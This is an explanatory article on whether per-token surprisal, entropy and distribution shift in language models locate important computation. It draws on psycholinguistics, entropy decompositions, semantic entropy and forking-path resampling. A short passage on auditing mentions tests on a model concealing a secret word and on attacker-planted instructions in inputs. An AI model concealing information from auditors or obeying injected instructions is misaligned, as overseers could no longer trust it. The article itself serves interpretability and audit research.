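# Do surprisal and distribution shift mark the tokens where important computation happens?

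## The claim and the per-token measures behind it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks and line breaks. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and together these probabilities are called the next-token distribution. A sampling routine picks one token from the distribution and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. Before they answer, current models often write reasoning text called a chain of thought, which can be thousands of tokens long for a hard question.

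Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside language models, want to know at which tokens a model did the computation that decided its answer. Many start with a shortcut, using the model's own probabilities to find which tokens were surprising, where the next token was uncertain, and where the prediction changed a lot from one stage to another. The claim is that these measures also mark where important computation happens, so someone with time to study only fifty of five thousand positions should choose the fifty with the highest scores.

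Surprisal and distribution shift are appealing mostly because they take little compute. The direct way to find out whether a position matters is to intervene there, for instance by activation patching, which means replacing the model's internal vectors with vectors from another run and measuring how the output changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) took internal vectors from each token of a worked arithmetic solution and inserted them into a run that had no worked solution. Each token position took about 29.6 seconds on a single graphics card, even though their model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The total time grows linearly with the length of the reasoning, so a 200-token solution would take more than an hour and a half.

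Activation verbalizers, models that describe another model's internal vectors in ordinary language, have the same problem. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that one description takes about 130 generated tokens, and a transcript under audit has hundreds to thousands of positions. Per-token probabilities need only one forward pass, a single run of the model over the text that gives the next-token distribution at every position.

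In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the shortcut in a typical way. To test whether a chain of thought reflects the computation behind the answer, they trace circuits, which are maps of the internal features that contribute to a prediction. Tracing a whole chain of thought takes too much compute, so they first discard the tokens where the model was least uncertain. They warn that uncertainty does not imply causal importance, and therefore rescore the remaining tokens by swapping in an alternative and regenerating the rest of the sentence. This second check can demote a token that passed the filter, but it cannot recover one that was discarded.

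### What happens in a forward pass

At each token position, the model keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, a vector that researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts out as a code for the token and then passes through a series of layers. The older model GPT-2 has 12 layers in its smallest version and 48 in its largest. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network processes the result at that position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into the next-token distribution.

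A researcher can also convert a middle layer's vector into a prediction. The logit lens does this by treating the vector as if it were the last layer's. The tuned lens first applies a small correction, learned separately for each layer. Applied layer by layer, either method gives a series of predictions that converges towards the final one. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) points out that the model fixes some predictions in its first layers and keeps changing others until the last.

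Each position can attend to every earlier one, so the vector at a token can carry information that has little to do with the next token. A model could compute something at a comma and use it forty tokens later without that computation showing in the next-token distribution at the comma.

### Surprisal, entropy and the divergences

Suppose a model has read "The meeting is on" and gives Monday a probability of 1/2, Tuesday 1/4, Thursday 1/8 and Friday 1/8. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log₂ p when the unit is bits. Monday would carry 1 bit of surprisal, Tuesday 2 bits, and Thursday and Friday 3 bits each. A token that was certain to come would carry none. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

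Entropy is the average surprisal of the whole distribution, weighted by the probabilities themselves:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over all tokens v.

For the meeting this gives ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely days would give 2 bits, the maximum for four options. The formula doesn't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the conclusion, so both can produce the same entropy.

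Varentropy is the variance of surprisal around that average. Here it is ½·1² + ¼·2² + ⅛·3² + ⅛·3² − 1.75², or about 0.69 bits squared. Distributions with the same entropy can differ in varentropy. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits and a varentropy of zero, because they all have the same surprisal. One token with probability 1/2 and four with probability 1/8 each also give an entropy of 2 bits, but a varentropy of 1 bit squared.

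The remaining measures compare two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of p from q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v)/q(v)],

the average number of extra bits it takes to encode tokens from p with a code built for q. It is zero when the two are the same, it has no upper limit, and swapping p and q generally changes the result. Between the meeting distribution and the uniform one over the same four days it is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits. The subtraction works for any distribution: the KL divergence to the uniform distribution is the logarithm of the number of options minus the entropy. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) proposes this deviation from uniformity as a measure of a token's information, but in its KL form the measure ranks positions exactly as entropy does, in reverse order.

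Unlike KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit. It is the average of the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, m = ½(p + q). For the meeting against the uniform distribution, it is about 0.06 bits.

### Which token each number describes

Here pₜ is the model's next-token distribution after it has read everything up to and including token xₜ. The surprisal of xₜ is −log pₜ₋₁(xₜ), because the model predicts xₜ at position t−1. The entropy at position t is the entropy of pₜ, which measures uncertainty about xₜ₊₁. In a table with one row per token, the surprisal and entropy on each row are therefore about two different tokens. The notation in papers can obscure this. In their table of signals, Torrielli and colleagues define pₜ as the distribution over the next token but write surprisal as −log pₜ(xₜ), which taken literally is the surprisal of xₜ appearing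 again as the next token.

Surprisal and entropy also relate to different stages of processing. Research on human reading makes a similar distinction. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2025) describes entropy as a reader's uncertainty just before a word and surprisal as reflecting the effort of integrating a word already seen. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) distinguishes anticipatory processing from responsive processing, which follows a word's identification. The distinction is strict in a transformer. The layers at t − 1 assign xₜ its probability without access to xₜ, so any processing of a surprising xₜ can only begin at position t. The entropy of pₜ describes the result of the computation in the layers at t.

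*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) gives an example in which surprisal and entropy differ widely. After "The capital of France is", the model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris", so the entropy is low. If the next word is "Tokyo" instead, its surprisal is very high. A search for high surprisal would therefore flag "Tokyo", but a search for high entropy would skip the preceding position, where the model makes its prediction. Such cases are rare in text the model samples itself, because the average surprisal of tokens sampled from a distribution equals its entropy. That constraint doesn't apply to prompts or other text the model didn't write, so the two measures can differ freely there.

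### Three kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" here means a change in the next-token distribution, whereas in most of machine learning it means that test data differ from training data. Researchers measure this change between three pairs of distributions.

A shift between layers is the difference between a middle layer's logit-lens prediction and the final prediction at the same position. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A shift between adjacent positions is the difference between pₜ and pₜ₋₁, and Torrielli and colleagues include it, as a KL divergence, among the thirteen signals they test. A shift between two models is the difference between their predictions at each position in the same text. The two are typically one model before and after some further training. Measuring this shift takes two forward passes instead of one, which is still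 little compute.

The shift between adjacent positions is harder to interpret than it looks, because pₜ and pₜ₋₁ are predictions of different tokens. In a text that records fair coin tosses as H and T, every token carries 1 bit of surprisal, but the next-token distribution never changes, so the shift is always zero. In the text "abababab", once the pattern is clear, no token has any surprisal, but the distribution flips completely at each step, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of 1 bit. Large shifts without surprise are also common in ordinary prose. A noun is likely after "the", and a verb is likely after the noun, so the distribution changes a great deal although nothing unexpected has happened.

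### Where the intuition comes from

The idea that surprise marks effort comes from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed that the time a reader spends on a word is proportional to its surprisal. Its model keeps every grammatical analysis of the sentence so far, each with its probability. It predicts a long reading time when a word rules out analyses that together held much of that probability. In "the horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and stumble at "fell", which makes sense only if someone raced the horse. With a toy grammar, Hale calculated a surprisal of about 5.9 bits at "fell" and no more than 1 bit at any earlier word.

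*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) derives the same formula differently. It assumes that a reader holds a probability distribution over all the complete structures the sentence might have, and that the effort at each word is the KL divergence of the distribution after the word from the distribution before it. When the word arrives, the probability of every structure that doesn't fit drops to zero, and the probability of every structure that does fit is multiplied by one over the word's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, and because the factor is the same for every surviving structure, the average equals the word's surprisal. For example, a word with probability 1/4 multiplies the probability of each surviving structure by four, which is an update of 2 bits.

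Surprisal and the shift between adjacent positions measure different things. The proof concerns distributions over whole structures, while the next-token distribution covers only the next step. In the coin-toss text, each toss halves the set of possible sequences, which is a 1-bit update in Levy's sense, but the prediction for the next toss doesn't change.

Surprisal theory has done well as an account of reading. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) found that surprisal from language models predicts reading times across five language families. Riccio and Maturo also cite more than 2.2 million English measurements in which reading time rises linearly with surprisal.

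Surprisal predicts reading times worst on the kind of sentence that inspired it. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, note that language-model surprisal drastically underpredicts the slowdown on garden-path sentences, like the one about the horse, and fails to rank different types of them by difficulty. They attribute this to the fact that surprisal combines the revision of the sentence's structure with whatever surprise remains once the structure is known. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" call for similar structural updates at the last word, though "table" is much less expected. A measure of the structural update alone fitted the reading times on garden-path sentences better.

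There is also some evidence that how a model reaches a prediction matters separately from the final probability. Riccio and Maturo used ten language models to compare words with equal surprisal in eight English reading corpora, and found that people read words more slowly when the models resolved them in later layers. The effect is small, about a third of what entropy adds, and varies a lot between corpora. The average gain was not distinguishable from zero when they treated the corpora as a sample (p = 0.37), although the gain over a control with shuffled layers was positive in seven of the eight.

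The more serious difficulty for the claim about language models is that surprisal reflects only the probabilities a network assigns, not how it computes them. Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck", meaning that any two processes that assign the same probabilities to words predict the same reading difficulty, whatever happens inside them. Levy counts this as a strength, and it suits a theory of reading meant to stay neutral about mental representations, but it makes surprisal much less useful for locating computation inside a network.

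Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared GPT-2 with Pythia-160M, another small model, on about 3,000 sentences that human volunteers had completed. The two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92. But under the logit lens, GPT-2's probabilities changed sharply at the end of the network, while Pythia's rose gradually from layer to layer. Some of this contrast may come from the lens, which works better on some models than others, and the paper attributes Pythia's gradual curve mostly to the geometry of the model's vectors. Still, no one could have inferred either curve from the surprisal values.

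### Every token gets the same layers

A standard transformer runs the same layers at every position, so it cannot slow down at a hard word as a reader can. The closest it comes is writing more tokens. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) observes that most large language models allocate a fixed amount of computation to every token. Attention requires more computation as the text grows longer, but the increase depends on length, not difficulty. So "more computation happened at this token" cannot mean that the model performed more operations there.

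The exceptions include early-exit models, which stop at an intermediate layer when a prediction looks settled, Mixture-of-Depths models, which choose which layers to use for each token, and some looped models, which repeat a block of layers a variable number of times. Moosa and colleagues built looped models of this kind and tested them on artificial tasks of known difficulty. The models used more repetitions on harder tasks without being instructed to. But they failed on inputs larger than those in training despite using extra repetitions, so extra operations did not guarantee useful work.

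A language model uses a fixed amount of computation per token, even if some tokens need less. Du, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Token Cost?*, estimated how much each token needs by finding the smallest model that predicts it correctly from the correct preceding text. A model with half a billion parameters reproduced 92 to 95% of the tokens in a 72-billion-parameter model's successful answers to mathematics and coding problems. The positions that needed a bigger model were partly the same across model families, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.48 after controlling for surprisal and position, so surprisal does not fully account for which tokens need a bigger model.

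The other 92 to 95% of tokens also matter, however. When the small model took over for one token, accuracy hardly changed. When it wrote 64 tokens in a row, accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points, and when it wrote the whole answer, accuracy fell by 54 points. The small model's high score depends on the preceding text being correct, and the large model had written that text.

### Five meanings of "important"

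If the number of operations is constant, "important computation" has to mean something else, and researchers mean at least five different things by it. Each has its own direct test, and people have also proposed measures for each that take little compute.

| A token is important if… | Direct test | Cheap measure on offer |
|---|---|---|
| it changes the answer | Put a different plausible token there, regenerate the rest many times, compare the final answers | Entropy |
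| training changes it | Compare the model before and after training, or train on selected tokens only | Entropy; shift between models |
| its prediction settles late | Read the prediction at every layer | Shift between layers |
| the answer relies on it | Remove the token or patch its vectors, see whether the answer survives | Entropy |
| it is worth reading in an audit | Have a verbalizer describe the position, judge whether the description concerns the threat | Surprisal; entropy; shift between adjacent positions |

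These five measures capture different properties of a token. When a model copies a number from the question into its working, the token is almost perfectly predictable and has no real alternative, but the answer may depend on it completely. When the model starts a sentence with "wait", it could easily have written something else, and the choice may change the path it takes, but the word itself holds no information that a later calculation needs.

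The results for entropy differ between two rows of the table. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) summarises a finding about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces what worked. Roughly 20% of the tokens in a chain of thought had high entropy, most of them connectives such as "wait" and "thus", and training on those tokens alone worked as well as training on every token. Entropy therefore looks like a good guide to where training has its effect.

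*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined how much of a finished chain of thought the answer relies on. The experiment kept only some of the tokens, restored the vectors those tokens had in the full text, and measured how many were needed to reach a set recovery threshold. Keeping numbers first required 9% of the text, choosing at random required 32%, and keeping the highest-entropy tokens first required 78%, so entropy did considerably worse than chance for this purpose.

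Late settling is a special case because the easily computed measure is also its definition: a token settles late if its prediction changes in the last layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* interprets late settling as a sign of more thinking. That interpretation needs evidence, but the paper takes it as a starting assumption.

Auditing has the least direct connection to the model's predictions, because which positions are worth reading depends on what the auditor is looking for. Torrielli and colleagues measured how often each signal ranks a relevant position above an irrelevant one, where 0.5 is chance. Surprisal scored between 0.49 and 0.63 across fourteen combinations of model and dataset. Relevant positions tended to have high entropy when a model was concealing a secret word, but low entropy when an attacker had planted instructions in the input.

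## What next-token uncertainty is made of

Entropy works for some of these purposes and fails for others partly because it adds up several kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a model solving a word problem has just finished a sentence. It may be unsure whether to start the next calculation or first write a connective such as "so" or "wait", which connective to use, and which number comes next. The entropy of the next-token distribution combines all three uncertainties into one value.

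### Separating connectives from content

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane separate these choices exactly. They draw up a list of scaffold tokens, meaning connectives, discourse markers and formatting, and count every other token as content. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens at a position, then

H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C.

The first term, H_b(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s), is the uncertainty about whether the next token will be scaffold or content. H_S is the entropy of the scaffold tokens after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, so it measures uncertainty about which connective comes next. H_C is the same quantity for the content tokens.

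The identity follows from the definition of surprisal. A connective with share p of the scaffold probability s has overall probability s·p, so its surprisal is −log₂ s − log₂ p. The first part is the surprisal of getting any connective, and the second is the surprisal of getting this particular one, given that it is a connective. The surprisal of content tokens splits the same way, and averaging over the whole vocabulary gives the three terms.

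In a hypothetical example, a model at position A is equally likely to write a connective or content. It has four equally likely connectives to choose from, but only one possible content token. At position B, the model is certain to write content and has three equally likely values to choose from.

| Source of uncertainty | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Connective or content, H_b(s) | 1 bit | 0 |
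| Which connective, s·H_S | ½ × 2 = 1 bit | 0 |
| Which content, (1 − s)·H_C | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Total entropy | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |

Position A has the highest raw entropy, but B is the only position where the content is still undecided. Someone using raw entropy to find where the model picks a value would therefore study the wrong position.

Surprisal has the same problem. If the model writes the content token at A, that token has 1 bit of surprisal even though no other content was possible. The whole bit comes from the connective the model could have written instead.

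The KL divergence between two distributions also splits into these three parts, with the content part weighted by 1 − s. Suppose two versions of a model both give scaffold tokens a total probability of 90% and agree on how likely each one is. If their predictions about content diverge by 1 bit, the total divergence is 0.1 bits. A large change in the content a model predicts can therefore look like a small distribution shift wherever a scaffold token is likely to come first.

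### How often connectives drive high entropy

The scaffold list in these experiments has 71 connectives, plus formatting strings, punctuation and whitespace. It leaves out mathematical operators such as "+" and "=" because they are part of the calculation. Papamichalis and Ruane ran GPT-2 and several Pythia models over reference solutions to GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. They also tested six Qwen2.5 models and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on reasoning text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Some of these models also wrote their own solutions to GSM8K and to the harder problems of MATH-500. None of the models has more than 3 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to current reasoning models.

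A position counted as scaffold-driven if the two scaffold terms together exceeded the content term. Among the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, 0 to 3% were scaffold-driven in GPT-2 and Pythia, 19 to 24% in the general, coding and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and 26 to 41% in the models trained on mathematics or distilled from R1.

The difference between general and reasoning models depends a lot on whose text they are processing. When the models read the same reference solutions, the share rose from 21% in the base Qwen2.5-1.5B to 28% in its mathematics version and 41% in the distilled model. When they wrote their own GSM8K solutions, the share was 35% in the base model, 33% in its instruction-tuned version and 35% in the distilled model.

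Even at 41%, uncertainty about content dominates most of the high-entropy positions. By contrast, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most high-entropy tokens are connectives, and that the lowest-entropy tokens tend to complete a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression. In the models that Papamichalis and Ruane measured, the token in the text was a scaffold token at only 13 to 33% of the high-entropy positions. The two papers use different models and define connectives differently, which may explain the gap. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found words like "Maybe" and "Wait" at uncertain positions, but also formula fragments such as "frac", "sqrt" and "theta".

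Ranking positions by H_C instead of raw entropy reversed the order of 12.5 to 22.7% of randomly chosen pairs. When models read reference solutions, 52 to 70% of the positions in the top 20% by one measure were also in the top 20% by the other. When the base Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote its own solutions, the overlap was only 16%, less than the 20% expected from two unrelated rankings.

H_C also causes some of this disagreement. It measures uncertainty about which content token would come next if the next token were a content token, however unlikely that is. If a connective has a 99% chance of coming next and the remaining 1% is split evenly among eight content tokens, H_C is 3 bits but adds only 0.03 bits to the total entropy. Such a position ranks high by H_C even though the model will almost never produce a content token there.

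The scaffold list also affects the results. When Papamichalis and Ruane added 81 function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, the scaffold-driven share for Pythia-410M rose from 0.4% to 28.9%. The identity holds for any list, but the 41% scaffold-driven figure depends on the list used. Comparing models using the same list is safer than relying on any single percentage.

### Whether connectives choose the strategy

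Treating connectives as noise is a mistake if they determine what the model does next. "Wait" may lead to a check of the previous step, and "so" to a conclusion. In that case, the real decision in the example happens at position A, and the content looks fixed only because the model hasn't yet chosen a direction.

Papamichalis and Ruane give a minimal example of this. A model first writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability. After "Wait" it always answers a, and after "So" it always answers b. The content term is zero at both positions, even though the two answers are equally likely. A search by content entropy would therefore miss the connective, which determines the answer, while a search by raw entropy would find it.

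To test whether real models behave like this, they put different connectives at the same position in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's reasoning and let the model continue until its first content token. The mutual information between the connective and the content token, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the content token from knowing the connective, was 0.81 nats (about 1.2 bits), with an interval of 0.76 to 0.85 nats. At least in this model, then, the choice of connective affects which content token follows.

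The mutual information is weaker evidence that connectives choose the strategy, because grammar alone would produce some of it. "Let" is on the scaffold list and "me" is not, so the figure rises because "me" often follows "let", even when the plan doesn't change. The measure can also miss real influence. If two connectives lead to the same first content token but to different conclusions ten tokens later, the mutual information is zero. The paper therefore uses the figure as proof that some information passes through the connectives, but not to estimate how much reaches the answer.

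Park and Lei (2026), in *Where Reasoning Breaks*, took chains of thought that had led to the right answer on deductive problems from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark and replaced one connective in each. A random replacement made the final answer wrong in 22.8% of cases, compared with 13.0% when they replaced a high-entropy token that was not a connective. Connectives therefore seem to matter more for the final answer than other uncertain positions.

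But replacing a connective with another from the same logical class, such as "but" with "however", still made the answer wrong in 21.7% of cases. If the effect depended on the logical relation, this swap should have done much less damage. The points where connectives appear may simply be sensitive to any disturbance. Park and Lei point instead to replacements that corrected wrong answers. In one model, replacing a causal connective such as "therefore" with one that introduces an example corrected 38.6% of wrong chains. That supports the strategy view for some swaps, but it doesn't explain why swapping near-synonyms did so much harm.

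Even if some connectives do set the direction of the reasoning, high entropy is a poor way to find them. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified planning tokens by collecting phrases of three to five words or word pieces, such as "let's try a different approach". They grouped phrases with similar meanings and kept the groups that recurred across many solutions. The planning tokens had higher entropy on average than the tokens used to carry out calculations, but they warn that most high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens.

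### Wording and meaning

Uncertainty at content tokens can also be about phrasing rather than meaning. A model may divide its probability between "large" and "big", or between a fraction written with a slash and one written with "frac". The scaffold split doesn't separate this uncertainty from uncertainty about meaning, because all of these tokens count as content.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring entropy over meanings. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

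1. Sample several continuations from the same starting text.
2. Group the continuations that mean the same thing. Two belong together if each one implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probability in each group and calculate the entropy over groups.

A common simplification is to use each group's share of the samples as its probability. Suppose someone asks which day a meeting is, and the four sampled answers are "Monday", "On Monday", "It's Monday" and "The meeting is on Monday". The entropy over wordings is 2 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero. If two of the four answers had been Tuesday, the semantic entropy would be 1 bit.

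Researchers first used this method to detect unreliable answers to short questions, but it works from any position in a text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies it to longer texts by sampling several completions of the same prefix. A connective then affects the result only if it splits the continuations into different conclusions.

Semantic entropy lacks the main advantage of per-token measures because it requires generating many continuations at each position, whereas ordinary entropy requires none. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) tries to recover this advantage by training a small classifier, or probe, to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal vectors. The probe needs sampled continuations only for its training data.

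Wang, Xu and colleagues use the same name for a related measure, the entropy of how often different planning phrases occur across a model's solutions. When they trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning, this measure rose steadily while the token entropy of the calculation steps fell. Most tokens are calculation tokens, so someone tracking only average token entropy would have concluded that the models were exploring less.

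### Why digits have low entropy

Digits, by contrast, often have low entropy even when they carry the text's key information. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* attributes this to the small number of options. When the context clearly calls for a number and each digit is its own token, the model chooses only among the tokens 0 to 9. Ten equally likely digits give an entropy of 3.3 bits, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows up to 16.6 bits.

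The small number of possible digits can't fully explain their low entropy. When Papamichalis and Ruane's models wrote their own solutions, the average entropy was between 0.09 and 0.56 nats, which is less than 1 bit. A digit's entropy could easily exceed that and still be far below its maximum. So the digits must also be predictable in context, either because the model is copying them from the problem or because it has already worked them out.

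The second case matters most for the claim that entropy marks important computation. After "17 × 24 =", a model that can multiply gives nearly all the probability to "4", then "0", then "8", while a model that can't spreads it over many digits. Entropy is low in the first model because the computation succeeded, so a search for high entropy would find these positions only in the model that can't multiply.

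### Not knowing

A model can also be uncertain because it lacks a fact. If it has no information about a stranger's birthday, it might spread its probability over all 365 days, which gives an entropy over dates of about 8.5 bits. That is far more than at either position in the earlier example, but no computation at that position would help, because nothing in the text could settle the date. The paper on entropy-based selection cites a similar warning from Ton and colleagues that a high-entropy step may be a real fork in the reasoning or just noise from too little training on that kind of task.

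A model can also have low entropy when it doesn't know the answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, so all the samples fall into one group and semantic entropy is zero. So although semantic entropy can exclude uncertainty about wording, it can't distinguish knowledge from a confident mistake.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch some of the wrong answers a model repeats, because the model may still give a low probability to the words it uses. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) provides modest evidence for this. On questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning, average token entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance, with a score of 0.603 where chance is 0.5.

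### Post-training changes the scale

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give good answers. This stage, called post-training, lowers next-token entropy in general, and the reduction is not tied to any particular decision.

The branching factor expresses average entropy as a number of equally likely options, so 1 bit corresponds to two options and 2 bits to four. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that post-training typically divides the branching factor by two to five. At the start of a response, it can fall from 12 to 1.2.

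The step of post-training that reduces next-token uncertainty most varies by model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured OLMo-2 models after training on example answers and again after training on preferences between answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the first step lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and the second by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the first step lowered it by 14.9% and the second by 25.6%. *The Alignment Tax* found that preference training lowered per-token entropy by 34% in another model, Zephyr.

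Next-token uncertainty can also depend on whether the model wrote the text it is reading. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, equivalent to 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely options. Some of this difference comes from comparing chat with web pages, so they also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap between its own answers and other models' answers was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion parameters and close to zero at about 2 billion. The base version of Llama, before post-training, had almost no gap.

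G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was. Changing that representation changed the entropy of the next prediction, so some positions may have high entropy because the token just before them was unexpected.

A fixed entropy threshold therefore selects very different amounts of text in different models. Within one model, the amount can also depend on who wrote the text. In G. and Lindsey's simulated conversations, entropy was much higher in the user's turns than in the assistant's, so ranking all positions in a transcript together would favour the user's text over the model's own reasoning.

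## Tokens where a different choice changes the answer

Uncertainty about the next token affects the answer only if the plausible tokens lead to different answers. A position where they do is called a fork. To test for a fork, a researcher puts each plausible token at the position, has the model generate the rest of the text many times, and counts the final answers. The share of continuations that end in each answer is the outcome distribution, which at a fork depends strongly on which token comes next.

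Suppose a model is equally likely to write "add" or "subtract" next, and its final answer will be either 12 or 15. The position is a fork if 90% of the continuations after "add" end in 12 and 90% of those after "subtract" end in 15, but not if the continuations split evenly between 12 and 15 after both words. The next-token entropy is 1 bit in both cases.

Some papers use "forking token" more loosely. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* applies the term to high-entropy tokens because they often lead to different branches of reasoning, but it selects them by entropy alone and doesn't check whether the branches end in different answers.

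### How entropy limits a fork

Entropy does set a limit on how much of a fork a position can be. Write A for the final answer, c for the text so far and X for the next token. The information that X carries about A is their mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty from seeing X:

I(A; X | c) = H(A | c) − Σ p(x | c) H(A | c, x), summed over all tokens x.

In the choice between "add" and "subtract", uncertainty about the answer falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits whichever word comes next, so the word carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer. In the other case, the word carries no information about the answer.

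Mutual information is symmetric. The same quantity is therefore the amount by which knowing the answer would reduce the uncertainty about the token, H(X | c) − H(X | c, A). The second term can't be negative, so

I(A; X | c) ≤ H(X | c).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the next-token distribution. A token can't carry more information about the answer than this entropy, so under ordinary sampling, a position where one token has nearly all the probability can't be much of a fork. But a position can have high entropy and carry no information about the answer, as when the probability is split between "big" and "large".

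Surprisal limits the effect of each individual token in a similar way. The outcome distribution before a token is the average of the outcome distributions after every possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. So a token with probability p can't raise the probability of any answer by more than a factor of 1/p. For example, a token with probability 0.8 can raise an answer's probability from 40% to at most 50%. The KL divergence of the outcome distribution after the token from the one before it is therefore at most −log₂ p, the token's surprisal.

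The contributions of all the tokens add up to a fixed total. The model starts with some uncertainty about the answer, H(A | prompt), and the finished text leaves none, because it contains the answer. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

H(A | prompt) = Σ E[I(A; Xₜ | X₁…Xₜ₋₁)], summed over all positions t,

where E is the average over the texts the model might write. This holds only on average. In a single text the uncertainty can also rise, for example when the model notices a mistake in an answer it had almost settled on.

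If four answers are equally likely at the start, the initial uncertainty about the answer is 2 bits. A 5,000-token chain of thought with an average entropy of 0.3 bits per token has 1,500 bits of entropy in total. At most 2 of those bits, or about 0.13%, concern the answer. The rest is uncertainty about wording, the order of the steps, and different routes to the same result. *ARES* (2025) uses the same per-token information about the answer to argue that reasoning gets longer as the number of high-entropy tokens grows.

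This calculation doesn't show where in the text the 2 bits are. If two tokens carry 1 bit each, both positions must have an entropy of at least 1 bit, so discarding every position below 1 bit keeps both, along with many positions unrelated to the answer. If the 2 bits are spread evenly over 5,000 tokens, no single token is a fork.

Entropy can also be low at a position where an unlikely token would change the answer. If a token that leads to 12 has a probability of 99% and a token that leads to 15 has a probability of 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Sampling picks the second token in about one run in a hundred, so the position has little effect on average. But a researcher who forces that token changes the answer every time. Unlike sampling, forcing measures how the later text responds to a token the model would almost never write, and that response can be large however low the entropy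 is.

### Resampling at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, proposed that texts contain individual tokens where a plausible alternative would lead to a very different outcome. They tested this on GPT-3.5, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks:

1. The model answers the question once, always taking the most likely token. This text is the base path.
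2. At each position, the researchers collect up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They put each of them at that position and have the model complete the text 30 times.
3. A second model, Gemini Flash, extracts the final answer from each continuation. Averaging the answers, weighted by the probabilities, gives an outcome distribution for the position.
4. The researchers turn the series of outcome distributions into a single curve by measuring how far each one is from the first.
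5. A statistical model divides the curve into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates how likely it is that the curve breaks abruptly at each position. These breaks are called change points.

In the clearest case, a HotpotQA question was about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely answer was Robin Tunney, the correct one. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of the wrong answer, Mia Sara, and from then on nearly all continuations ended in that answer. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the distribution of final answers was completely different.

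The surprisal limit implies that this fork had high entropy. Before token 34, Mia Sara was a less likely answer than Robin Tunney, so its probability was below 50%. It then rose to almost 100%, so the probability of the token "Mia" must have been about 50% or less. Because "Mia" was also the most likely token, the entropy was at least about 1 bit.

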